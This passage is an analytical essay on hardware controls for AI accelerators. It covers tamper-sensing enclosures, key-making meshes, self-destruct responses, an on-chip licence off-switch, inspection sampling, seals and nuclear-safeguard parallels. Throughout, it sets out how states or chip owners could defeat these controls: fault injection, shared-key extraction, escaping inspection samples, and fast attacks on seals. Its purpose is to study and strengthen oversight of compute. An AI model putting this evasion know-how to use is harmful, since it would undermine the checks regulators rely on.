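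The small boundary, with protection integrated into the accelerator, is the slowest to deploy. Adding it to the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. By this estimate, protected chips would replace unprotected ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. A box around a tray or rack can be fitted to existing accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident version could be ready in one to three years. But because the box would be added after manufacture, an attacker could divert or alter accelerators before they were enclosed.

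A designer can also put one boundary inside another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies that fear theft by foreign intelligence services, requires this for the machines that handle the most sensitive model weights. Each accelerator needs tamper protection wherever it holds unencrypted data, including its compute cores and memory. The rack around it has to reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, and the building needs its own protection. The draft doesn't specify how to protect the accelerator. It tells buyers to negotiate with chipmakers early, because such features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts.

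AI companies have their own reason to pay for tamper protection, since it helps protect their model weights. Commercial demand could therefore produce much of the technology that compute governance needs. However, a company can let its trusted technicians open the enclosure, while a regulator would need protection that also guards against those technicians.

### Sensing an intruder

Most intrusion sensors measure a physical property of the enclosure and compare it with a reference value. The oldest kind is a conductive mesh, a long, thin track that zigzags across the inside of the walls. A circuit passes a small current through the track and measures its resistance. A cut breaks the current, and a short circuit between two stretches of track lowers the resistance, so either can raise the alarm. The mesh's main weaknesses are that an attacker may get through the gaps between tracks, or connect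 a bypass around a stretch of track before cutting it. Attackers have managed such bypasses on some older devices.

Measuring capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to hold electric charge, can detect a drill even if it doesn't cut a track. Capacitance depends on the shape of the tracks and the material between them, so it can change when the drill removes some of that material. But a circuit sensitive enough to detect a fine drill may also react to moisture or ageing.

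Temperature is a problem for both, especially around an accelerator. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 percent per degree Celsius. If an accelerator goes from idle to full load and warms the mesh by 40 degrees, the resistance rises by about 16 percent with no intruder present. An alarm threshold wide enough to allow for that change would miss small disturbances. Designers usually compare neighbouring tracks, which warm up together, and trigger the alarm only when one changes and the other does not. This works less well if the chip heats one part of the wall more than another.

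Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure instead of its walls. A transmitter sends out radio waves, and a receiver records the pattern they form after bouncing around the interior. A new object or a moved part changes the pattern, and a change above a set threshold triggers the alarm. The method could suit an enclosure with openings for air because it doesn't need an unbroken surface. Petrie and Aarne note that detection tests of the prototype they cite had used only metallic probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect other materials. Fans and flowing coolant could also disturb the signal, and a designer would have to filter out these disturbances without also filtering out signs of an intrusion.

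None of these sensors detects every attack. An attacker may interfere with the power supply instead of breaching the walls, or use a laser or other radiation. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest additional sensors for light, radiation, voltage, temperature and the rate of temperature change. They also suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one central alarm.

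### A key made from the enclosure

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations produce a device-specific key. An enclosure with a mesh in its walls can serve as one. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, so a circuit can measure the mesh at power-on, turn the results into a key and use it to decrypt the secrets inside. The key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. If someone drills through the wall during that time, the measurements give a different key and the secrets remain encrypted.

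The measurements never repeat perfectly, so the circuit needs an error-correcting code that turns slightly different readings into the same key. If the mesh yields 1,000 bits, and heat and age can flip up to 50 of them, the code has to correct at least 50 errors. A hole that flips 30 bits might then go unnoticed when heat and age have flipped only 10. A code that corrects more errors makes the device more reliable, but it also allows an intruder to make a larger hole without being detected.

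Petrie and Aarne describe other limits of PUF enclosures. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch an intruder while the device is running. O'Gara and colleagues describe a solution in which the circuit that derives the key then switches to ordinary monitoring and erases the key if it detects tampering. While the device is running, the key exists as electrical signals, which an attacker might read with fine probes or a laser. The designer can place the wires that carry these signals where nobody can reach them without damaging the mesh.

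The third limit matters most for a licence. Losing the key stops an accelerator only if the key protected something it can't run without, such as its firmware. But all accelerators of the same model may use the same firmware, so a state that obtained one unencrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could load it into every accelerator whose enclosure it had opened.

Buyers should also check which kind of PUF a vendor means. The more common kind derives a key from memory cells on the chip and, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, doesn't protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

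### Reporting, erasing and destroying

The mildest response to an alarm is to report it. An intruder could block the report, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signed signal that all is well, and that someone investigate whenever the signal stops. Reporting could deter a company that wants to break a rule secretly. A stronger response is to erase the keys, which keeps model weights away from a thief and prevents a compromised accelerator from signing false statements.

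Neither would do much against an overt attacker, such as a state that withdraws from a treaty and opens the enclosures. Such an attacker no longer wants to prove that it obeys the rules, so it doesn't need the attestation keys if the accelerators can still compute. The enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before the intruder can reach the disabling mechanism.

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

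- Capacitors inside the enclosure could send a destructive voltage through the chip. This needs only fairly simple additions to an existing board.
- The chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, like those that store data in the RP2350, and work only while they are in a particular state. An alarm would then change many of them at once. This has to be part of the chip's original design.
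- A thin reactive layer on the chip could produce enough heat to destroy it, which is the most experimental of the three.

Permanently disabling the accelerators also makes it expensive to learn how to break in. If a state needs a hundred failed attempts to perfect a method, it loses a hundred accelerators if each enclosure holds one, or 7,200 if each holds a full rack of 72. The larger loss partly offsets the advantage that racks give to an attacker who succeeds.

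But a mechanism that can destroy an accelerator can also be used as a weapon. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing a flexHEG might hide a way to sabotage other countries' accelerators. A rival without access to the alarm's software could do the same if it could cause a false alarm from outside, for example by disturbing the power supply. A treaty partner would want evidence that this was impossible before installing such enclosures in its largest data centres.

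### Power in storage

Sensors need power to detect an intruder, but an accelerator may spend weeks in transit and months in a warehouse. Mains power can also fail after installation. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery inside or outside the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest supplying power throughout shipment, as hauliers already do for refrigerated goods.

Tamper monitoring can use little energy. A circuit that draws a thousandth of a watt uses about 8.8 watt-hours a year (0.001 W × 8,760 hours), roughly half of what a phone battery holds. Radio sensing would probably need more because it has to transmit. If the tamper response relies on a capacitor, the battery must also keep the capacitor charged.

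It is harder to decide what the enclosure should do when its battery runs down. If it does nothing, an attacker can wait for the sensors to stop. If it treats low power as an attack and destroys the chip, a delayed shipment could ruin an entire order. A PUF enclosure avoids this choice because damage to the mesh is still there when the power returns, but it can't destroy the chip without power. The best design may use a battery for the active response and a PUF to protect the secrets if the battery dies, although the accelerator would then have both systems' sources of error.

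### Getting the heat out

A Blackwell accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to cross the tamper-protection boundary. Existing designs give little guidance, since much of the research on hardware security concerns smartcards and other low-power chips.

One option is to put the sensing layer between the chip and its cooler. The temperature difference across a flat layer is

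Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*),

where *P* is the power, *d* the thickness of the layer, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Take a chip with a surface of 16 square centimetres and a plastic sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick. Ordinary plastic has a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre and degree, so the difference is

1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C.

A plastic mesh like the one around IBM's 4758 can't go between an accelerator and its cooler, because it would trap far more heat than the chip could survive. A ceramic that conducts heat a hundred times better than the plastic would keep the temperature difference across the layer below 4 degrees, but somebody would have to build a reliable sensor into it.

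The alternative is to enclose the cooler too. Air cooling then requires openings in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path inside, and using radio sensing to check that the foam is undisturbed. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings to remove the same heat, but the pipes for a rack of 72 accelerators would still be a few centimetres wide. The accelerators give off about 86 kilowatts, and removing that heat with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about two litres a second.

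A closed loop of liquid could cool the chips without open pipes. It would carry heat to a heat exchanger in the wall, where a second loop would take the heat away without the liquids mixing. The inner loop's pump and coolant would be inside the enclosure, so nobody could service them without opening it.

### The price of false alarms

With 100,000 single-accelerator enclosures that destroy their contents on an alarm, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent a year, the expected loss is

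100,000 × 0.001 = 100 accelerators a year.

If false alarms disabled 100 of 100,000 accelerators a year, replacing them at an assumed price of $30,000 each would cost $3 million, a thousandth of what all the accelerators cost. The effect on training would also be small, because at Meta's rate of interruptions, 100,000 accelerators would have about 20,000 interruptions a year even without false alarms.

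So a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would probably be acceptable, whereas at 1 percent the same data centre would lose 1,000 accelerators a year. It is unknown whether an enclosure around a hot accelerator can achieve the lower rate. O’Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts could cause trouble in a large cluster, and Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives as a design goal, but neither gives a measured rate.

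The average could also be misleading. The calculation works for any mix of causes, but a failed cooling system or a faulty software update could set off every alarm in a building at once. The owner might then lose no accelerators for ten years and a thousand in the eleventh.

Using more sensors makes false alarms more common. If ten sensors each have a 0.01 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, and any one of them can trigger the response, the combined rate is about 0.1 percent a year. Requiring two to agree would make false alarms very rare if the sensors don't share a cause of error, but an intruder could then set off one sensor without triggering the response. A designer might let one sensor erase the keys, which an authorised party can replace, and require two to destroy the chip.

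False alarms can also hide real attacks. If false alarms occur independently and average 100 a year, the yearly total will typically vary by about ten in either direction. A company could ruin ten accelerators while practising an attack and report them as false alarms without making the total look suspicious. An authority would have to examine the ruined units to detect this.

### An off-switch throughout the chip

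Petrie's embedded off-switch needs no enclosure. Each of its security blocks performs a small but essential task, such as routing data to the left or right, and stops when its allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. If any part of an accelerator fails to do its job, the overall result is wrong, so the owner can't just use the parts that still work. The owner would have to defeat every block, whereas an attacker usually needs only one opening.

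The main circuit in each block checks a digital signature. Petrie cites a compact version with about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors a gate, this comes to 36,000. He rounds it up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks, the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is indeed 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Strictly speaking, this is a share of the transistors, not of the area. Memory packs transistors more densely than logic does, and an accelerator contains a lot of memory, so the blocks could take up somewhat more than 0.5 percent of the chip.

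The case against physical editing looks strong. Suppose an attacker must alter all 10,000 blocks, and a single mistake ruins the chip.

| Chance that one alteration succeeds | Chance that the chip survives all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 90% |

Even at one minute each, the alterations would take a machine about a week per chip. Anderson reports that renting a focused ion beam costs a hundred dollars an hour, so a week costs about $17,000. A rich attacker could afford this, so the protection depends mainly on how often an alteration fails. Petrie adds that the features on advanced chips are smaller than most common ion beams can resolve, and designers can put the security circuits right next to the essential ones to make mistakes more likely.

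Fault injection is a more serious threat, because one disturbance of the power supply can affect many blocks at once. Petrie proposes that the blocks make their checks at random times, so that a disturbance affects only a few at the critical moment. This may not be enough, because if each disturbance made one block in a hundred wrongly pass its check, and those blocks kept their new allowance, about 900 disturbances would get nearly all 10,000 blocks past the check. He also suggests adding detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a disturbance, which the design seems to need to stop the successes from adding up.

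Citing experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari objects that such defences take up space, and that 40,000 transistors "appears tight" for a block with glitch detectors, random masking and cryptography whose running time reveals nothing secret. The objection is right about the detectors but less convincing about masking and running time, because those defences protect secrets, and Petrie's main design checks signatures with a public key that anyone may read. Some of Petrie's alternative blocks do store secret keys and would need them.

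A chip could accommodate the extra area in any case. If hardening made every block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would use 2.5 percent of the transistors, and at ten times they would use 5 percent. A designer could also use only 1,000 blocks, which would take up 0.5 percent even at ten times the size. Even if the small block in the paper is too weak, as the objection suggests, a stronger one could still be practical.

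Communication could be a bigger difficulty. Each block produces its own 16-byte random number, so for every round of licences a chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 160 kilobytes, and 100,000 such chips send out 16 gigabytes. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip fits a chip with fewer than a thousand blocks.) Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a company that keeps its data centre disconnected from the internet would worry that model weights were being sent out with them, a concern Petrie acknowledges.

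The off-switch also does less than an enclosure. It can stop an unlicensed accelerator, but it doesn't hide model weights or protect a record of past work. An enclosure with a single guarantee processor can do both and is easier to harden, as Ansari notes, but it is a single point of failure. The off-switch and the enclosure would work well together, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among the defences against circuit editing. The off-switch is so far only a design, and adding it requires the chipmaker's cooperation. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus four years for them to become widespread.

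### Prototypes and products

Development of enclosures for accelerators has been slow. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an overview on an internet forum, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. The overview says that progress appears to have stalled and that no flexHEG project was active at the time of writing. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use at high resolution to check what an accelerator is doing, but it doesn't test whether an enclosure can keep an attacker out.

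The start-up TamperSec is developing tamper protection that owners can add to existing high-performance servers, and another start-up, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* found little public information about how secure either product is. Without results from an independent team that tried to break in, a regulator can judge the products only by the companies' own descriptions.

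Private Machines, the maker of the ENFORCER devices, has had more outside testing. *Private Machines*, a partner listing on the website of the software company HashiCorp, describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-2. If the description is accurate, an accredited laboratory has checked a tamper-responsive enclosure as large as a server, which is evidence that size alone doesn't rule out level 4. But FIPS 140-2 certificates are now historical, and the test would not show that the same enclosure could cool several 1,200-watt accelerators.

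*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, gives more detailed results from a project to destroy GPUs when an alarm is triggered. The speaker argued that small commercial detonators would be cheaper and simpler than custom-made mechanisms. Licensed specialists carried out eight trials with various explosives and arrangements. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect.

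The speaker concluded that the method was effective when properly arranged. The trials suggest that it can work, but they hardly show that it is reliable, since no arrangement succeeded more than once or twice. They also tested only the destruction, and the speaker left integrating it with advanced tamper sensors to future work. The product would need approval for transport, and it would have to contain the explosion safely even during deliberate tampering. A data centre with 100 false alarms a year would have an explosion every three or four days, so operators would probably prefer fuses or capacitors.

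*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites a 2024 forecast by the think tank CNAS that a complete hardware system able to withstand attacks by states would take four to eight years, and tentatively subtracts one year for progress since then. The forecast seems to assume that chipmakers would lead the work, which they have not done so far.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that states can likely defeat even the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is unknown. A treaty would depend heavily on that cost. If it were $1,000, enclosures would barely slow down a state that wanted to unlock thousands of accelerators. If it were $1 million, unlocking as many accelerators as DeepSeek used would cost about $2 billion, and buying or making unprotected chips might be cheaper.

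A team of attackers could begin to measure the resources an attack requires by breaking into a series of identical enclosures and recording the time, equipment and ruined accelerators for each. The first success would mostly reflect the work of developing the method, so the tenth would be closer to what a state would need for each further unit. Petrie and Aarne recommend such tests for a first tamper-evident enclosure, which they think would take two to ten person-years to adapt from existing methods. For enclosures meant to stop a state that attacks openly, they suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge what is feasible.

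## Relying on hardware that can be broken

A large training run takes thousands of accelerators; DeepSeek, for example, used 2,048 and Meta used 16,000. A regulator who wants to prevent a forbidden training run can therefore tolerate attackers breaking a few chips, as long as breaking thousands is too expensive or too likely to be detected.

Some rules cannot tolerate even a few compromised chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that fine-tuning or running a model in a forbidden way might take only a few compromised chips, and that stealing a powerful model might take only one.

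### The cost of unlocking thousands of chips

Developing an attack has a fixed cost *F*, and applying it has a cost *c* for each chip. If an unlocked chip is worth *V* to the attacker, an attack on *N* chips pays when

*F* + *cN* < *VN*,

which is the same as *N* > *F* / (*V* − *c*). Suppose that developing the method costs $20 million and an unlocked chip is worth $30,000, roughly the price of an accelerator. If each chip then costs $1,000 to unlock, the attacker breaks even at about 690 chips. At $25,000 per chip, it takes 4,000. At $30,000 or more the attack never pays, however many chips the attacker has.

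| Chips unlocked | Gain if *c* is almost zero | Gain if *c* = $1,000 | Gain if *c* = $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −$5 million | −$5.5 million | −$17.5 million |
| 2,048 | $41 million | $39 million | −$10 million |
| 16,000 | $460 million | $444 million | $60 million |

Raising the cost of unlocking each chip from $1,000 to $25,000 would make it unprofitable to unlock as many chips as DeepSeek used. If the cost per chip stayed at $1,000 and the cost of developing the method doubled, the attacker would still gain $19 million. So a designer who has to choose should usually make the attack harder to repeat rather than harder to develop.

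The attacker's cost per unlocked chip includes the chips ruined in failed attempts. If one attempt in five destroys a $30,000 accelerator, the attacker loses one for every four unlocked, which adds $7,500 to the cost of each.

The value of an unlocked chip is the hardest number to estimate. For a smuggler, it may be close to the market price. A state that would pay $2 billion for a forbidden model and needs 2,048 chips to train it might value each chip at almost $1 million, and no enclosure on the market is known to cost that much to break. However, nobody would pay more to unlock a chip than to get the same computing power elsewhere, so if unprotected chips sell for $60,000 each on the black market, an unlocked one is worth at most that much. Stopping the supply of unprotected chips therefore gives attackers a stronger reason to break the protected ones.

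*Intel SGX Explained* (2016), which *TEE Chip Attacks* quotes, applies the same reasoning to a single processor. The processor's designer can hope that nobody will attack it if an attack costs more than one compromised chip is worth. *TEE Chip Attacks* adds that this reasoning doesn't cover attackers who aren't motivated by money.

### Class breaks and shared keys

A class break brings *c* close to zero. For a single attacker with thousands of chips, this is hardly better than a *c* of $1,000, as the table shows. The difference matters more for small attackers. Among a hundred smugglers with a hundred accelerators each, none could afford a $20 million research project alone, because each one's chips are worth only $3 million. But if somebody develops a method that can be shared as a file and sells it to all of them, the research costs $2,000 for each of their 10,000 chips, which they can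 afford.

A key shared by every chip likewise brings the cost of forging further attestations close to zero. Giving each chip its own key doesn't help much if the chips share something else. According to *Intel SGX Explained*, Intel's patents describe chips that store their individual keys in fuses, encrypted with a second key that is hard-wired into the circuit. Every chip made from the same mask, the template for printing the circuit, has the same second key. The fuses are large enough to read with a good microscope, but the wiring is much finer. An attacker would have to reverse engineer the wiring once to get the shared key, and would then only have to photograph the fuses of each further chip. Photographing the fuses tends to destroy the chip, so *c* would fall a long way but not to zero. The patents may not match what Intel sells, and later patents add a key from a physically unclonable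 function.

A regulator could ask the manufacturer to list everything that is the same in all its chips. The list can never be empty, because accelerators of one model have the same circuit and usually the same firmware, including any flaws.

### Finding one tampered chip

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of its chips, and an inspector who examines a tampered chip notices with probability *d*. One randomly chosen inspection then exposes the owner with probability *fd*. The chance that at least one of *n* inspections does so is

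1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

With 1 percent of the chips tampered with and 300 inspections, the results are as follows.

| Chance of noticing a tampered chip (*d*) | Chance of discovery with 300 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

Halving *d* doubles the number of inspections needed. If a quick look reveals half of all tampering and a thorough examination reveals all of it, the thorough examination is worthwhile if it takes less than twice as long.

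The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on what share of the stock has been tampered with. If inspectors never miss a tampered chip, finding at least one of 2,048 with 95 percent probability takes about 145 inspections in a stock of 100,000 and about 14,600 in a stock of ten million. If only one chip in 100,000 has been tampered with, 300 inspections have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. Sampling therefore gives almost no protection against the theft of a model, for which one tampered chip can be enough.

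Shavit (2023) proposed a monitoring scheme based on this idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). At random moments, each accelerator's firmware would briefly freeze the chip and record a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep records of every training run, and when an inspector read a chip's fingerprints, the owner would have to show which run had produced them. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's attestation and its checks on firmware, so inspectors would also look for physical damage. Finding one chip with an incriminating fingerprint or signs of tampering would be enough to expose the whole run.

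Shavit's formula for the number of inspections has the same structure as the one above. The fraction *f* is the number of chips that the forbidden run needs, divided by the number the owner has. In place of *d* is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the inspection period. With an average of one snapshot in ten days and a period of 30 days, this is

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 95%.

A training run of about 10²⁵ operations, spread over a year, needs 314 H100s. If the owner has 100,000 of these chips, inspectors must examine 771 of them a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching the run. That chance applies only to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because a fingerprint from the permitted part of a run isn't evidence of a violation.

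Shavit estimated that about 232,000 inspections a year would be needed worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 chips a year per inspector, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. But each inspector would have to check four or five chips every working day. If a proper search for tampering took a full day per chip, the job would need more than a thousand inspectors. A rule that applied only to training runs ten times larger would need about a tenth as many inspections. Faster chips and more efficient training methods increase the number of inspections needed, because a forbidden run then uses fewer chips and is harder to find.

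The risk of discovery deters an owner only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from the attack. Suppose a company with 100,000 accelerators could gain $39 million by unlocking 2,048 of them at $1,000 each. If inspectors check 300 accelerators at random and have a 50 percent chance of noticing tampering on each one that has been unlocked, they have about a 95 percent chance of catching the company. A penalty of more than about $41 million would then make the attack unprofitable on average, and a fine of that size is realistic for a company that can afford so many accelerators. It would not deter an attacker who makes no attempt to hide the tampering, for whom the only remaining deterrent is the cost of unlocking each chip.

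### How an owner could escape the sample

The 78 percent figure holds only if each inspection has an independent chance of success, and inspections for tampering do not. If an owner uses one method on all its chips, the inspectors' procedure may reveal that method every time or never. If these two possibilities are equally likely, the chance of discovery falls to about 48 percent, and no number of inspections can raise it above 50 percent.

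Shavit argues that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. This is reasonable for attacks that open the package. But the attacks on server memory used boards that an owner can remove, and side-channel measurements may leave no trace. For such methods, *d* could be close to zero.

Inspectors also can't sample a chip that isn't on their list. Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners that starts at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips. Whoever last held a missing wafer or chip would be responsible for it. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The scheme would also have to exempt some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, because firmware can't reliably distinguish that work from training. The scheme's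 guarantee covers only the chips that owners submit to monitoring.

Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, so inspecting any one owner would be unlikely to reveal it. Shavit therefore treats all owners as one, which is why the worldwide sample is very large. Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors visit data centres, chip factories and the machines that make chips. They expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained industrial buildings and for AI researchers whose behaviour suggests they have joined a secret project.

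Chips may be compromised before they reach an owner. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of one in every thousand finished devices and imaging some of them in detail. If someone has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With ten compromised devices, it is only 1 percent. Even if the sample contains a compromised device, the laboratory may not recognise the flaw.

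When an inspector asks for a particular chip, a dishonest owner may present an untampered one instead. Shavit proposes that the inspector check the serial number burned into the chip, which would expose replicas like those in the Super Micro case. But an owner who has already extracted a chip's identity key might be able to make another device impersonate it, so inspectors would also want to compare a physical feature. An owner could also report a tampered chip as broken, so Aarne and Petrie want failed devices sent to a trusted facility for destruction.

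Advance notice helps an owner who can undo the tampering, for instance by removing a memory interposer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device log when it is switched on and off, and that owners explain any period when it was off, since someone could have tampered with it then. A tampered device could falsify its log, so they also suggest cameras.

Finally, the owner has to keep letting inspectors in. IAEA (2025) describes the agency's attempts to restart inspections in Iran after military attacks on its nuclear facilities. The Director General insisted that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but the agency could not send inspectors in without Iran's cooperation. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. That works well for a company in peacetime, but a state under attack may have other reasons for keeping foreigners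 out of its most important buildings.

### Seals that fail in seconds

Infrequent inspections depend on seals or other lasting traces to reveal tampering. Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent 15 years testing seals. They counted a seal as defeated if an attacker could open and reseal it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without the usual inspection detecting this. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports 393 successful attacks on 244 kinds of seal, from simple mechanical ones to expensive electronic ones. One practised person could defeat every kind using low-tech methods.

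| Fastest attack on each seal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to think of it | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

In the cost model, *F* and *c* are both tiny. At the median figures, one person could defeat 2,048 seals in about 24 hours of work, with $184 of supplies. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds to the average attack. Los Alamos National Laboratory had announced similar findings from earlier tests, in which defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours.

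The evidence is stronger for some of the 393 attacks than for others. In only 14 percent of cases, seal users or inspectors examined attacked seals and failed to notice the tampering, and half of these cases were properly blind tests. For another 52 percent, users agreed after a demonstration or a briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34 percent, the team relied on its own judgement. Even so, inspectors who had never seen an attacked seal would probably have missed many of these attacks. The seals were on sale two decades ago, mostly for containers, meters and similar uses, so the attack times don't apply to a tamper-evident enclosure designed for an accelerator. No comparable tests of such enclosures seem to exist.

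Johnston found that about 60 percent of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often changed how people installed and inspected the seal than the seal itself. Another 27 percent had countermeasures that were feasible but more difficult. Inspectors need to know how attackers would defeat the particular seal they are inspecting, and should practise on examples.

He also saw a basic flaw in ordinary seals. A seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, which gives the intruder time to remove the evidence or fit a new seal. His team built almost two dozen prototypes of what he calls "anti-evidence" seals. The user stores information in the seal when closing it, and the seal erases it at the first sign of tampering. The intruder then has no evidence to remove and can't restore the erased information. A PUF enclosure uses a similar principle.

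### What nuclear inspectors do about it

The IAEA, which Ansari and others suggest as a model for AI, has relied on its traditional seal since the 1960s. The seal is a copper and brass capsule, about the size of a coin, that joins the ends of a wire looped around a container or hatch. IAEA's *Small device big effect* describes how an inspector checks the wire and the container, then cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters. The IAEA records unique markings inside the capsule before it issues the seal, so an intruder who fits a counterfeit has to reproduce markings that are invisible while the seal is closed.

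The inspector doesn't learn the result until the seal reaches headquarters. Newer designs avoid this delay. Closing the COBRA seal cuts some strands of a fibre-optic cable at random, which produces a pattern that inspectors can check on site. A recent seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate has patterns etched into its surfaces, and the IAEA says inspectors can verify it in the field too.

Better seals are only part of the answer, because nuclear safeguards also rely on other checks. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the basic method is to count and measure nuclear material and compare the results with the state's accounts, and seals and cameras complement this. ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a chapter from the European association for safeguards research, explains that seals and surveillance let inspectors concentrate their measurements at key points. If inspectors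 distrust a seal, they can measure the material again. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, ran 1,376 cameras, carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, took 600 environmental samples and bought 1,768 satellite images.

Compute governance could copy the layers of nuclear safeguards, but it has no equivalent of measuring the nuclear material. Accelerators are as easy to count as fuel rods. But an inspector can also weigh a container of uranium or count the neutrons it emits, while an accelerator whose licence check has been removed weighs the same as an intact one. Detecting the removal might take detailed imaging that destroys the chip.

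Undeclared AI training is also harder to detect than undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three locations that Iran had not declared. Training a model leaves no particles behind, and the heat and power consumption that could reveal a secret data centre stop when it is switched off.

The nuclear system has its own critics. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, argue that seals and standard encryption do not protect monitoring data well enough, especially against physical and electronic attacks. The monitoring equipment sits in a building owned by the inspected state, as would a camera watching a row of servers. *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, a letter in Physics Today, says that the IAEA does no meaningful background checks on its inspectors, any of whom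 could help a state defeat a seal. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, recommend that teams simulate attacks to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. They also warn against confusing an inventory with security. A complete register of accelerators would likewise show who should have each chip, but not whether someone had altered it.

### Checks from outside the chip

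If nobody can rely on a chip's internals, a regulator can monitor the chip from outside, but each way of doing this requires trusting something else.

| Check | What it can reveal | What the regulator must trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity meters | A large, steady load | That there is no hidden power supply |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | The companies, and their willingness to share records |
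| Network taps | Traffic between servers | That the taps cover every cable |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether the owner's account of the run is true | The computers that repeat it |
| Guards and cameras | Someone opening or removing a server | The guards, the cameras and the owner's continued consent |

Electricity meters are already in place and could help detect the training of a large model, which uses a lot of power for weeks. But Ansari notes that climate simulations and other heavy computing look similar, and that nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting training this way. Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity as well as power use has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If 100 of 10,000 jobs on a cloud are AI training, and the software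 misclassifies 5 percent of each kind, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one alarm in six would be correct.

A customer who wants to hide a training run can divide it among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. The companies would have to compare their records to detect this.

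Network taps have a similar problem with training spread over distant sites. INTELLECT-1, a model trained this way, exchanged updates between sites only once every 38 minutes, so its traffic looked quite different from that of an ordinary training cluster. Chip inspections don't have this weakness, because a run needs roughly the same number of accelerators wherever they are, and each is just as likely to be sampled.

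Repeating part of the work can show whether an owner is telling the truth about a training run. Under Shavit's proposal, the owner first hands over only digital fingerprints of the training data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. The full files later go to an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. The two sides repeat short segments of the run there and compare the results, so the regulator learns whether the run obeyed the rules without seeing the model. Shavit expects that maintaining such a cluster could be quite challenging, and a reliable method for detecting faked records did not yet exist in 2023. Both sides must still trust the cluster's own chips, but two rivals can jointly choose, guard and inspect one cluster much more easily than every data centre in both countries.

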